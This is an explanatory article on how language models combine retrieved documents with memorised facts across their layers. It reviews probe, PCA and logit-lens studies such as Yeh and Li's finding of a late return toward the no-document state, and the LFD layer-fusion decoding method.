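# How language models combine retrieved documents with memorised facts, layer by layer

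## How a model answers a question with a document in its prompt

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of question answering in which a search step fetches documents and a language model then writes an answer with those documents in its prompt, the text it receives as input. Without documents, the model has only its weights to work from: the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. Asai, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval*, write the two arrangements as

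$$y = f_\theta(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad y = f_\theta(x, z),$$

where $x$ is the question, $\theta$ the weights, $z$ the retrieved text and $y$ the answer. Engineers have tried several ways of getting $z$ into a model, some of which need new layers and new training. The usual way, and the one people now generally mean by RAG, leaves the model alone and joins the text of $z$ to the question.

An answer can come from the document or from parametric knowledge, the facts stored in the model's weights during training (also called memorised facts, or memory). Information from both passes through the same stack of layers before the model produces the first word of its answer. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, disagree about what those layers do with it.

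### One question, three documents

*How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (Yeh and Li, 2026) includes three passages for the question "Who set fire to his guitar at the Monterey Pop festival in 1967?" The answer is Jimi Hendrix.

The relevant passage is about breaking guitars on stage. A musician recalls smashing one and carrying on as though he had meant to. The key sentence follows, stating that Hendrix sometimes set fire to his guitar, "most notably at the Monterey Pop Festival". The distracting passage is the blurb for an episode of a music show. It advertises a showdown at Monterey Pop in 1967 and urges the listener to "burn it up", but doesn't mention Hendrix. The random passage discusses the casting of Warren Beatty in *Splendour in the Grass* and Richard Beymer in *West Side Story*.

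A relevant document generally contains the correct answer or partial information that supports it. A distracting document closely resembles the question but doesn't help answer it. A random document is also a real search result, but for a different question in the same dataset.

### From text to hidden states

A language model first splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of Gemma 3, one of the models in Yeh and Li's study, has about 262,000 entries, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). Names often take several tokens. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchLens* that one Llama model uses four for "Colosseum".

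The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers then revises one layer at a time. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state at that layer. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for example, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state.

Layers revise by adding. Each one has two parts, an attention part and a feed-forward part, and each part computes a vector and adds it to what is already there. Write $h_{l,i}$ for the hidden state of the token at position $i$ after layer $l$. In a typical modern decoder, the kind of network that writes text one token at a time, the update is

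$$h'_{l,i} = h_{l-1,i} + \mathrm{Attn}_l\big(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{l-1,1}), \ldots, \mathrm{Norm}(h_{l-1,i})\big)$$

$$h_{l,i} = h'_{l,i} + \mathrm{FFN}_l\big(\mathrm{Norm}(h'_{l,i})\big).$$

$\mathrm{Norm}$ rescales a vector to a standard size. The first line, which *Weight Patching* (2026) gives for all positions at once, uses the states of earlier tokens, while the second uses only the token's own state. All these models perform the additions, but other details vary. Gemma 3, for example, normalises again after each part.

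Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named the running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, it equals the token's original vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Whatever one layer writes therefore stays in the sum unless a later layer writes something that cancels it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this. A late layer can thus weaken the document's influence by subtracting what the document contributed, or by adding enough in favour of another answer to outweigh it.

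The attention part consists of many attention heads working in parallel. A head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. It gives each available token a weight, averages transformed versions of their states by those weights, and adds the result to the current token's stream:

$$\mathrm{out}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j .$$

Here $x_j$ is the normalised state at position $j$, $A_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head copies and in what form. If a head at the end of the prompt puts most of its weight on "Hendrix" in the relevant passage, information about that name is added to the final token's stream. In Gemma 3, however, five of every six layers attend only to a window of 1,024 tokens. One of Yeh and Li's 256-word passages normally fits inside this window, but four together usually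 do not. In that case, only the remaining layers can copy directly from the start of the prompt to the end.

The feed-forward part (FFN, or MLP) transforms each token's vector separately. Researchers often treat it as the store of facts, because earlier work found that feed-forward layers behave like a lookup table, in which a pattern in the incoming vector triggers an output that favours particular words. However, attention and feed-forward layers both handle memorised facts as well as information from the document. If a feed-forward layer retrieves a memorised fact at the "Monterey Pop" tokens, only an attention head can bring that fact to the end of the prompt, and feed-forward layers at that position also process what the heads have copied from the document.

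### Why the last prompt token matters

The sum in the attention formula stops at position $i$: no token can draw on tokens that come after it. The last prompt token, the final token before the answer begins, is therefore the only one with access to the whole prompt. After the last layer $L$, the model multiplies that token's normalised state by an output matrix $W_U$ to get one score per vocabulary entry, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

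$$p(\text{first answer token}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_{L,\text{last}})\big).$$

Because the formula has no other inputs, a prompt with a document and one without would give the same probabilities for the first answer token if they produced the same final state at this position. This is the reason for comparing the state at the last prompt token with the no-document state, which is the hidden state at the same place when the model receives the question alone.

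The guarantee applies to only one token. To generate the next, the model appends the token it has chosen and runs again, and the new positions can attend to the document again. The first word may not determine the answer, since "The guitarist was Jimi Hendrix" and "The document does not say" both begin with "The".

### Base and instruction-tuned models

A base model has only been pretrained, meaning it has learned to predict the next token in text (14 trillion tokens for the largest Gemma 3). An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Its prompts usually contain markers that show whose turn it is, so a prompt in Gemma 3's chat format ends with the marker that opens the model's turn rather than the question mark after "1967".

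To reduce invented answers, Google DeepMind included data in the second round of training that encourages a model to attribute its answers to the text in the prompt, to hedge and to refuse. Such data trains a model to abstain, which means declining to answer, for example because the document lacks the information.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, mapped the layers and tokens at which hidden states affect a model's true-or-false judgement of simple factual statements. The maps for the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B were nearly the same, with correlations of 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets. The direction in hidden-state space associated with refusal did differ between base and tuned models, but that experiment tested refusals of harmful requests, not refusals to answer for lack of evidence.

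### Agreement, conflict and missing memory

Suppose a model answers "Jimi Hendrix" without any document, and the relevant passage gives the same answer. If the model gives that answer with the passage in its prompt, the output alone doesn't show whether it came from the passage or from memory.

In a knowledge conflict, the document's answer differs from the one the model memorised. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, give the example of a question about which disease Nikola Tesla contracted in 1873. Without a document, the model gives its memorised answer, malaria. The document contains the contextual answer, cholera, which is correct. Earlier experimenters mostly created conflicts by adding a false claim to the document when the model's memorised answer was correct. For example, one passage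 described the fashion designer Mary Quant as the guardian of the gates of heaven.

The choice of document seems to matter a lot. The survey *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) lists some studies in which models rely too much on memory and others in which they follow the document. Kortukov and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B with real, correct documents that conflicted with its memorised answers. Averaged over six datasets, the model kept its wrong memorised answer in only 1.6% of conflicts, switched to the correct answer in 77.0%, and gave a different wrong answer in 21.3%. They had chosen the prompt wording that gave the best accuracy with documents, which probably made the model more likely to follow them. Even so, any account in which late layers return to memory has to be consistent with the finding that models usually give the document's answer when the document is good.

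The remaining case is missing memory: the model has no usable answer of its own, and the document is the only source.

Yeh and Li sort questions more coarsely. They call a question easy for a given model if the model answers it correctly without any document, and hard otherwise. Of 200 questions from PopQA, a dataset about lesser-known people and things, 66 were easy for Gemma 3 27B and 152 for the larger Qwen3-Next-80B. A question about Tesla's illness is hard both for a model that would have answered "malaria" and for a model with nothing stored about the illness, but a document has to overcome a rival answer only in the first case.

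### Tools for looking inside

Lincroft and colleagues divide the field's methods into observational and interventional ones. Observational methods, such as cosine similarity, principal component analysis, linear probes and the logit lens, examine hidden states without altering them. Interventional methods, such as ablation and activation patching, change something inside the model and measure the effect on its output.

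Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Comparing the hidden states at the last prompt token with and without the Hendrix passage shows how much the passage changes the state's direction, but not what changed in its content.

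Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the next most variable direction at right angles to it, and so on. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces its use on the hidden states of a language-processing network back to 1991. Researchers usually plot only the first two directions, so two groups of states that overlap in the plot may still be well separated in the thousands of other dimensions.

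A linear probe, introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), is a simple classifier trained on hidden states. To test whether a layer distinguishes prompts containing the Hendrix passage from prompts containing the film passage, one fits a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ and sorts each state $h$ by the sign of $w \cdot h + b$. High accuracy on new examples shows that a weighted sum can extract this information from the layer, but not that later layers use it. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) cautions that the implications of a successful probe are less obvious than they look.

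The logit lens applies the model's own output matrix to a middle layer's hidden state, as if that layer were the last. This ranks the possible next tokens at each layer, so one can look for the first layer where "Jimi" ranks highest. Early layers often produce words with no apparent connection to the answer. Lincroft and colleagues add that later layers may overwrite a top-ranked token, and that the model may depend on information that never appears as a top-ranked token.

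Researchers ablate a component by replacing its output with zeros or with its average over many prompts, then checking how the model's behaviour changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, slightly prefer the average, since zero has no special meaning inside a network. Both replacements can push the model into states it doesn't normally enter. Some models also have backup heads, which partly take over when an experimenter disables the usual ones, so ablation can make an important component look less important than it is.

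Activation patching replaces an internal vector in one run with the vector from another run. For the guitar question, one could run the model on the relevant passage and save its hidden states, then run it on a copy that names Eric Clapton instead, replacing the last prompt token's state at, say, layer 20 with the saved one. If the answer changes from Clapton to Hendrix, that state was sufficient to carry the document's answer. Patching in the opposite direction, from the Clapton run into the Hendrix run, tests whether the state was necessary, and the two tests can disagree when several components do the same job. As Heimersheim and Nanda stress, patching detects only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Because the question and the weights are the same in both runs, this experiment would detect components that respond to the name in the document but could entirely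 miss those that recall memorised facts.

### Three accounts of the same layers

Researchers have proposed three accounts of how a model uses a document to answer a question. In the first, middle layers hold the document's information, and late layers shift the last prompt token's state back toward memory. In the second, the document suppresses the recall of memorised facts early, before a competing answer has fully formed. In the third, late layers only convert whichever answer is already ahead into a form that the output matrix can decode, without favouring either the document or memory.

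## The hidden-state study that found a late return toward memory

Yeh and Li released their study in February 2026 and published it that July in Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Three of their five observations concern the last layer. With a random document in the prompt, the last prompt token's state ends up far from its state without any document, and the model tends to decline to answer. With a relevant document, it ends up close to the no-document state, even when several unhelpful documents accompany the relevant one.

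The other two observations concern how the states change across layers. Random documents become distinguishable in earlier layers than distracting ones do. With a relevant document, the state is far from the no-document state through many of the layers, then moves toward it in the later ones. Yeh and Li use this movement to explain why a relevant document appears to change the state so little by the end. In their account, the later layers undo part of a change that was plainly visible in the middle layers.

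### The models, questions and documents

The three main models, Gemma3-27B, Llama4-17B and Qwen3-Next-80B, are instruction-tuned. "Llama4-17B" is Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has about 109 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion of them for any one token, according to Hugging Face's *Llama4* documentation page.

Yeh and Li drew 200 questions at random from each of four datasets. TriviaQA collects questions from trivia and quiz-league websites. Natural Questions (NQ) contains queries people typed into Google, with short answers that annotators found in Wikipedia. PopQA's questions come from the database Wikidata. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that take several unstated steps to answer, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop.

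For every question they retrieved 20 passages from MassiveDS, an open collection of about 1.4 trillion tokens of web pages and specialist texts. GPT-5 then sorted the passages according to written definitions. A passage counts as relevant even if it only supplies an intermediate fact needed to reach the answer, and as distracting if it supports a wrong answer. A passage crediting Eric Clapton with the burning guitar would therefore count as distracting, like the music-show blurb.

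GPT-5 also labelled each of the models' answers as correct, incorrect or an abstention. Yeh and Li checked its work by labelling 50 items by hand for each of the two tasks. They disagreed with one of its 50 answer labels. They agreed with all its "relevant" labels, and found that fewer than 5% of the documents it labelled distracting indirectly supported the answer. The samples are small, but errors at that rate could hardly produce the differences between document types described below.

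On an easy question, a relevant document supports the answer the model would have given anyway. Most of the 200 TriviaQA questions were easy (150 for Gemma, 158 for Llama and 159 for Qwen), so the study mainly covers documents that agree with the model's memory. Much other work in this area deliberately creates conflicts between the two.

Yeh and Li took all the hidden states from the last prompt token because it directly influences what the model writes. They name this choice as the main limit of their analysis, since it leaves out what happens at the document's tokens and while the model writes its response.

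### Llama 4 from layer 12 to layer 46

Yeh and Li's PCA plots for Llama 4 on TriviaQA illustrate the layer-by-layer pattern most clearly. They show the model's hidden states at layers 12, 23, 35 and 46. Hugging Face's default configuration for this model has 48 layers, so layer 35, which Yeh and Li call the middle layer, is nearly three quarters of the way up.

At layer 12, the states for prompts with relevant, distracting and random documents largely overlap, while the states for prompts without a document lie well away from them. So at this depth, the plot mostly reflects whether the prompt contains a document, and very little of the document's content.

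By layer 23, the random documents form their own cluster. Yeh and Li infer that a model can fairly easily detect a coarse mismatch between question and document. The guitar example makes this plausible, since a passage about casting Warren Beatty shares almost nothing with a question about Monterey Pop.

The hidden states for relevant and distracting documents stay mixed for much longer, until around layer 35, and separate only partly even in the last layer. The music-show blurb mentions both Monterey Pop and 1967, so the model can't tell from the topic alone that it is useless. Yeh and Li suggest that telling the two apart takes higher-level reasoning about meaning as well as memorised knowledge. They think RAG benefits from the early detection of random documents but suffers from the late, incomplete detection of distracting ones, because search engines return many passages that resemble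 the question.

The return happens between layers 35 and 46. Until then, the states for relevant documents are far from the no-document states, but they gradually move toward them and are close by layer 46.

### Measuring the gap with linear probes

A PCA plot shows only two of the 5,120 directions in Llama 4's hidden states, so Yeh and Li also trained linear probes to distinguish pairs of conditions, such as prompts with no document and prompts with a relevant one. They first used PCA to reduce each state to 16 numbers and rescaled the result to length 1. They trained each probe on 80% of the data, tested it on the remaining 20%, and repeated this with ten random seeds.

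Besides accuracy, they report how far the test states lie, on average, from the boundary that the probe draws between the two groups:

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\frac{w^\top x_i + b}{\lVert w\rVert_2}\right| .$$

Here $x_i$ is one of the $N$ rescaled test states, and $w$ and $b$ are the probe's weights and constant. Because every state has length 1, none can be more than 1 away from a boundary through the origin. A distance near 1 would mean that the states are nearly perpendicular to the boundary. A distance near 0 would mean that most of the differences between states are unrelated to the two conditions the probe compares.

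The distance matters here because accuracy barely changes. On TriviaQA, the probe separates no-document from relevant-document prompts almost perfectly in both the middle layers and the last layer, but the average distance falls. Each cell in the table gives the distance in a middle layer, followed by the distance in the last layer.

| No document vs. relevant document | TriviaQA | NQ | PopQA | StrategyQA |
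|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 0.54 → 0.31 | 0.56 → 0.37 | 0.73 → 0.41 | 0.57 → 0.40 |
| Llama4-17B | 0.57 → 0.43 | 0.46 → 0.40 | 0.61 → 0.53 | 0.46 → 0.44 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.44 → 0.25 | 0.48 → 0.28 | 0.59 → 0.31 | 0.50 → 0.24 |

The distance falls in all twelve cases. On TriviaQA it drops by 43% for Gemma and Qwen and by 25% for Llama, with a standard deviation across seeds of about 0.01. This consistency is good evidence that the pattern in the plots isn't an accident of the two directions chosen. The size of the drop varies a lot, though. Llama 4, the model in the plots described above, has the smallest drop on every dataset and almost none on StrategyQA.

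In the last layer, random documents leave the hidden state farther from its no-document state than relevant documents do. On TriviaQA, the distance is 0.78 for random documents and 0.31 for relevant ones in Gemma, 0.71 and 0.43 in Llama, and 0.54 and 0.25 in Qwen. So the top of the network does not return every prompt to its no-document state. The prompt with the relevant Hendrix passage ends up fairly near that state, much nearer than the prompt with the random Warren Beatty passage.

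The probes also support the claim that document types overlap in early layers, though less firmly for some models than for others. Random guessing between two equally large groups would score 0.5. In an early layer, probes separating relevant from random documents on TriviaQA scored 0.49 for Gemma, 0.62 for Llama and 0.64 for Qwen. Qwen reached 0.77 on PopQA, so that layer already contains some information about a document's relevance. None of the probes compares relevant with distracting documents, so the evidence that those two types separate late comes only from the plots.

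### One relevant document among several

Real searches return a mixture of relevant and irrelevant documents, so Yeh and Li also tested prompts that combined one relevant document with three distracting or three random ones. In the last layer, the states for these mixed prompts were close to the states for the relevant document alone. The relevant document seems to anchor the state, so the other documents move it rather little.

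Yeh and Li trained probes to tell whether a relevant document appeared alone or with distracting ones. On TriviaQA, the probes were 66% accurate for Gemma, 70% for Llama and 60% for Qwen, with average distances between 0.20 and 0.26. Results were similar on NQ and PopQA, but on StrategyQA accuracy was 98% for Gemma and 93% for Llama, although the distances stayed small. On that dataset, the extra documents change the hidden state in a way that is easy to detect, even if the change is small.

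The models' answers mostly fit the anchoring description. Gemma could answer all the easy TriviaQA questions without documents, but it answered 8.4% correctly when given only distracting documents and 1.7% when given only random ones. With a relevant document alone, it answered 90.4% correctly. Adding three distracting documents lowered this to 82.6%, and adding three random ones lowered it to 87.7%.

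Distracting documents reduced accuracy on easy questions for every model and dataset, by 0.9 to 8.7 percentage points. Random documents often made little difference, and accuracy rose slightly in four of the twelve cases. The large exception was Gemma on StrategyQA, where three random documents reduced accuracy from 72.7% to 58.3%. Questions that need several facts may be easier to disrupt, since one relevant passage may supply only one of them, but Llama and Qwen had no comparable loss.

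Yeh and Li suggest that if one good document protects a model against the bad ones, engineers can retrieve more passages and filter them less, provided that at least one is likely to be relevant. They tested this by giving the models all 20 retrieved passages. Compared with a relevant document alone, this raised accuracy on easy NQ questions by between 5.5 and 9.4 points for every model, possibly because the 20 passages included several useful ones. On easy PopQA questions, it lowered accuracy by between 3.8 and 5.9 points for every model. The advice therefore holds only for some kinds of question, and the results for hard questions differ again.

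### Does a relevant document make the model more confident?

A relevant document may leave the final state near where it would have been without the document. Yeh and Li propose that such a document acts primarily as a "confirmation signal", especially on easy questions, making the model more certain of an answer it already has.

They tested this on questions that a model answers correctly both without a document and with a relevant one. For each response they averaged the log-probability that the model assigned to its tokens, so that long and short responses could be compared. For a response with the tokens $y_1$ to $y_n$, the score is

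$$s = \frac{1}{n}\Big[\log p(y_1 \mid x, z) + \log p(y_2 \mid x, z, y_1) + \cdots + \log p(y_n \mid x, z, y_1, \ldots, y_{n-1})\Big],$$

where $x$ is the question with its instructions and $z$ is the relevant document. The score without a document is the same formula without $z$. A higher score means that the model gave more probability to the words it wrote. Yeh and Li then used a paired t-test to check whether the scores were higher with the document. The t-statistic is the average difference between the two scores divided by the standard error of that average, so it measures how reliable the difference is and not how large.

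| t-statistic (positive = more confident with the document) | TriviaQA | NQ | PopQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 3.1 | −1.8 | −1.3 | 14.4 |
| Llama4-17B | 5.4 | −2.8 | 2.1 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 9.5 | 1.0 | −0.7 | 12.2 |

Seven of the twelve results are significant in the predicted direction. All three models were significantly more confident with the document on TriviaQA and StrategyQA, but only Llama was on PopQA, and none was on NQ. In four cases, average confidence was lower with the document than without it. The test is one-tailed and only detects increases, so Llama's result on NQ can't count as a finding, even though −2.8 is further from zero than the 2.1 that counts in favour of the hypothesis on PopQA.

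All five failures fall on NQ and PopQA, which Yeh and Li describe as the harder datasets. The confirmation reading therefore fits best where models already know most of the answers. But on NQ and PopQA too, the relevant-document state ends up closer to the no-document state than it was midway through the layers. A late return can evidently occur without any measurable gain in confidence, so the two findings need separate explanations, or at least an explanation that doesn't treat one as a sign of the other.

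### From similar states to reliance on memory

Yeh and Li move from these measurements to a claim about memory in a few steps. They first argue that, in the middle layers, the last prompt token's state contains information from the relevant document. Their evidence is the wide gap between the states with and without that document, which a probe can detect almost without error. This shows that the state reflects whether a relevant document is present, but not that it contains the answer, "Hendrix", although that is natural to expect when the model goes on to give that answer.

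The evidence is stronger that the late state resembles the no-document state, because the plots and the probes agree and the probe distance falls in every model and dataset. A probe can still distinguish the two kinds of prompt in the last layer, so the document's effect has shrunk but not disappeared.

The remaining premise, mostly unstated, is that the no-document state represents parametric knowledge. When a model receives only the question, whatever its final state contains about the answer must come from its weights. If so, a state that moves toward the no-document state is moving toward what the model would have produced from memory.

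The researchers conclude that the final layers "progressively emphasize the model's internal knowledge" and reduce the influence of the retrieved text. In one place they describe later layers as "reconciling" the document with memory, which would mean both have influence, but elsewhere they describe parametric knowledge as dominant. The probe distances fit the first description better, particularly for Llama 4.

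The comparison with random documents is probably the best evidence that the late return involves memory. Random documents leave the state far away, so the return depends on what the document contains. If the late layers had drawn every prompt to a similar place, any processing common to all prompts could have caused the return, and it would be weak evidence about memory. PopQA offers some further support. Most PopQA questions were hard for Gemma, yet its probe distance on them fell by 44%, about as much as on TriviaQA. If the probe used easy and hard questions together, the return is not confined to cases in which document and memory agree on the right answer.

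Yeh and Li describe their work as diagnostic, and every step of the argument relies on observing hidden states without changing them. They didn't, for example, remove the late layers' contributions to see whether the model would then follow the document more closely. This limitation matters most for the third premise, since two final states could also be close simply because the model is about to give the same answer in both cases.

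Yeh and Li found a similar late return toward memory in the base versions of Gemma and Llama, so they attribute it to transformer decoders in general and not to instruction tuning. They expect the return to help when the document agrees with memory, because it filters out noise and steadies the answer. When the model has no correct answer in memory, they expect it to weaken the influence of the document, the only source that could have supplied one. They suggest this as a reason why retrieval helps less than it should on hard questions.

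## Other evidence for the late shift, and methods that try to undo it

Yeh and Li only observed hidden states. Three earlier groups had also concluded that late layers weaken a document's influence, and each built a method to counteract this. One group deleted the answer from the document, another tracked the answer's probability across layers, and the third compared truthful responses with invented ones. All three did much of their work on Llama2-7B, a 32-layer model that Meta released in 2023, so their evidence is less varied than might be expected from three studies.

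### Deleting the answer from the document

Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *LFD*, investigated why adding irrelevant documents to a prompt that already contains the answer sometimes makes a model more accurate. To see what happens inside the model, they gave Llama2-7B questions from NQ with one document that contained the answer, then deleted the text that supplied the answer and ran the model again. For the guitar question, this would mean deleting only the sentence about Hendrix from the passage. They repeated the comparison with 4, 8 and 12 irrelevant Wikipedia documents added to both prompts.

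Their first measure, SimHidden, is a cosine similarity:

$$\mathrm{SimHidden}_l = \cos\big(h_l(P),\, h_l(\hat P)\big).$$

$P$ is the original prompt, $\hat P$ is the prompt without the answer text, and $h_l$ is the output of layer $l$'s feed-forward part at the last prompt token. A low value means that deleting the answer makes a large difference at that layer.

The second measure, DiffAttn, concerns the attention heads:

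$$\mathrm{DiffAttn}_l = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{JSD}\big(\alpha_{l,m}\,\Vert\,\hat\alpha_{l,m}\big).$$

Here $\alpha_{l,m}$ is the set of attention weights that head $m$ assigns from the last prompt token, and $\hat\alpha_{l,m}$ is the set it assigns when it cannot attend to the answer text. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ. It ranges from 0, when they are identical, to $\ln 2$ (about 0.69), when they don't overlap. Blocking the answer text leaves the proportions among the other tokens unchanged, so a head's divergence depends only on the share of attention that the answer text had received. DiffAttn therefore measures how much the last prompt token attends to the answer.

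In layers 1 to 14, deleting the answer made little difference to SimHidden or DiffAttn. SimHidden then fell steadily from layer 15 to layer 26 and rose by up to 0.1 in layers 27 to 32. DiffAttn peaked at layer 21 and later fell by up to about 0.06. Sun, Xie and colleagues infer that layers 1 to 14 handle local context, layers 15 to 26 integrate the document, and layers 27 to 32 rely mainly on parametric knowledge.

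They found the same three phases on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, and in Mistral-7B, DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B, where the last phase was shorter and covered only the final three layers. Since the phases appear in four models from different developers, the rebound is unlikely to be specific to Llama 2.

This comparison is better controlled than Yeh and Li's in one respect, because both prompts contain a document on the same subject. Any difference between them must therefore come from the answer text, not from the presence of a document. But the comparison is weaker evidence about memory, because the rebound shows only that the last layers' outputs depend less on the answer text than the outputs just before them did, not what they depend on instead. Sun, Xie and colleagues themselves mention that the model may be processing information it has already captured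 from the document, which would require no return to memory. The timing fits this suggestion quite well. Attention to the answer peaks six layers before the rebound begins in Llama2-7B and ten layers before in Qwen3-8B, as one would expect if the heads finish copying and later layers work on what they copied.

### Mixing a middle layer into the output

Layer Fused Decoding (LFD), the method that gives the paper its name, combines the prediction of a middle layer with that of the last layer. To choose the middle layer, it computes an Internal Knowledge Score for each candidate:

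$$\mathrm{IKS}_l = \mathrm{JSD}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(W_U h_l^{\mathrm{in}})\,\Vert\,\mathrm{softmax}(W_U h_l^{\mathrm{out}})\big).$$

The two vectors are the input and output of the layer's feed-forward part, read through the logit lens. A high score means the feed-forward part changes the next-token prediction a lot. Sun, Xie and colleagues attribute such changes to memorised facts, although it might change a prediction for other reasons. LFD picks the lowest-scoring layer in the second half of the model.

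It then adds the log-probabilities from that layer, $m$, to those from the last layer, $L$:

$$f(t) = \log p_m(t) + \log p_L(t).$$

LFD first discards any token whose middle-layer score falls below a cutoff set from the last layer's highest scores. It then adds the log-probabilities from the two layers, which is the same as multiplying the probabilities. Suppose the answer in the document is "Real Madrid", but the last layer gives "Barcelona" a probability of 0.5 and "Real Madrid" 0.4. If the middle layer gives Barcelona 0.2 and Real Madrid 0.6, the products are 0.10 and 0.24, so the model answers "Real Madrid".

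Sun, Xie and colleagues compared LFD with greedy decoding, which always outputs the most probable token, and with a control that fuses a randomly chosen intermediate layer. Every prompt included documents containing the answer. RGB is a benchmark for the use of retrieved text, and 2WikiMultihopQA, like HotpotQA, has questions that each require several facts. Each cell lists the percentage accuracy of greedy decoding, the random-layer control and LFD, in that order.

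| | NQ | RGB | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 57.45 / 59.28 / 59.49 | 89.00 / 89.00 / 90.67 | 42.37 / 43.13 / 45.28 | 29.04 / 29.78 / 31.44 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.30 / 62.70 / 63.57 | 89.00 / 91.33 / 93.67 | 58.84 / 60.09 / 60.79 | 53.85 / 55.41 / 56.80 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 52.50 / 48.58 / 54.12 | 82.33 / 67.00 / 82.67 | 38.83 / 37.57 / 45.33 | 26.09 / 34.03 / 42.85 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.18 / 73.57 / 73.80 | 95.71 / 95.67 / 96.00 | 67.59 / 69.70 / 70.16 | 62.50 / 62.89 / 63.01 |

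LFD beats both alternatives in all sixteen cases, but often by a small margin. For Llama2-7B on NQ, the model and dataset from which Sun, Xie and colleagues derived their theory, LFD gains 2.04 points and a random layer gains 1.83. Averaged over all four datasets for Llama, Mistral and Qwen, LFD gains 2.1 points and a random layer 1.1. About half of the benefit for these models therefore comes from mixing in another layer, regardless of which one. Combining two imperfect predictions often works better than using either alone, and that would be true even if the late layers had no special connection with memory.

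For DeepSeek-7B, by contrast, the choice of layer clearly matters. Using a random layer lowers its accuracy on three of the four datasets, by more than 15 points on RGB. LFD raises accuracy on all four, including by 16.8 points on 2WikiMultihopQA.

Depth matters for the other models too, at least roughly. When Sun, Xie and colleagues restricted the choice to layers in the first half of Llama2-7B, accuracy on NQ was 57.58%, almost exactly the greedy result, and accuracy on HotpotQA was below the greedy result. The best single layers were 24 to 26 on NQ and 22 on HotpotQA, all before the rebound. The layer theory predicts this pattern, but it would also appear if the logit lens can't decode the answer until well into the second half. The experiments don't separate these explanations.

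A further difficulty is that, in one of the paper's own examples, the error LFD corrected did not come from the model's memory. Llama2-7B was asked which battle won the Texans their independence, with a document about the Battle of San Jacinto in the prompt. It picked the wrong detail from the document and answered "18 minutes", the length of the fight. LFD corrected this to the Battle of San Jacinto. Such errors may be common, since the model in Kortukov and colleagues' tests rarely kept its memorised answer but often gave a different wrong one.

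The effects of the irrelevant documents that prompted the study don't fully fit the theory either. Adding twelve of them raised Llama2-7B's accuracy on NQ to 63.83%, well above LFD, and combining them with LFD raised it to 66.22%. The same treatment cut Mistral-7B's accuracy on 2WikiMultihopQA from 53.85% to 27.95%. Both models show the three phases, so that pattern alone doesn't explain why irrelevant text helps or harms. LFD has the practical advantage of being faster. It takes 1.24 times as long per token as greedy decoding, compared with 3.07 times for the twelve extra documents.

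### The answer's probability at each layer

Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement*, asked at which layer one can most easily read the document's answer from the hidden state. Their measure, V-usable information, is the amount of information about an answer $Y$ that a given family of functions $\mathcal V$ can extract from a state:

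$$I_{\mathcal V}(h_l \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid h_l),$$

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid h_l) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V}\,\mathbb E\big[-\ln f[h_l](Y)\big].$$

$H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer for a reader that isn't given the state, and $H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid h_l)$ is the uncertainty that remains for the best reader in the family when it is given the state. V-usable information can increase from layer to layer because computation may turn the answer into a form that the chosen readers can use, whereas in standard information theory, processing a signal can never add information about its source.

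In practice, Yuan and colleagues use a single reader, the logit lens. The first term is the same for every layer, so the differences between layers depend only on the average log-probability that the lens gives to the correct answer token.

They plotted this for several models on CounterFact, a collection of simple facts. Each prompt states a fact and then restates it in other words with the answer left out. For example, one prompt calls Danielle Darrieux "a native French" and continues with "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is". In most of the models, the answer's log-probability rises over several layers and then levels off or falls. In the Llama models, it is generally higher in some intermediate layers than in the last. The lens reading at the last layer is the model's actual output, so in these cases the answer ends up less probable than it was in the earlier readings.

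Yuan and colleagues interpret the fall as a loss of contextual information. In their example, the document's answer, "Google", ranks first at layer 26, but the model outputs "Apple". The plotted curves, however, come from prompts that state true facts, and the researchers kept only those for which the model predicted the right answer. The model therefore gave the document's answer every time, despite the fall. The curves show that late layers can make a model less certain of an answer stated in a document, whether or not the model took it from there, but they include no cases in which the model gave a memorised answer instead.

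### Turning down the later layers

The simplest way to avoid a late loss is to skip the late layers. In early exit, the model stops at a chosen layer and applies its output matrix there, so the logit-lens reading becomes the model's output. Yuan and colleagues used early exit as a baseline, choosing whichever layer gave the best accuracy.

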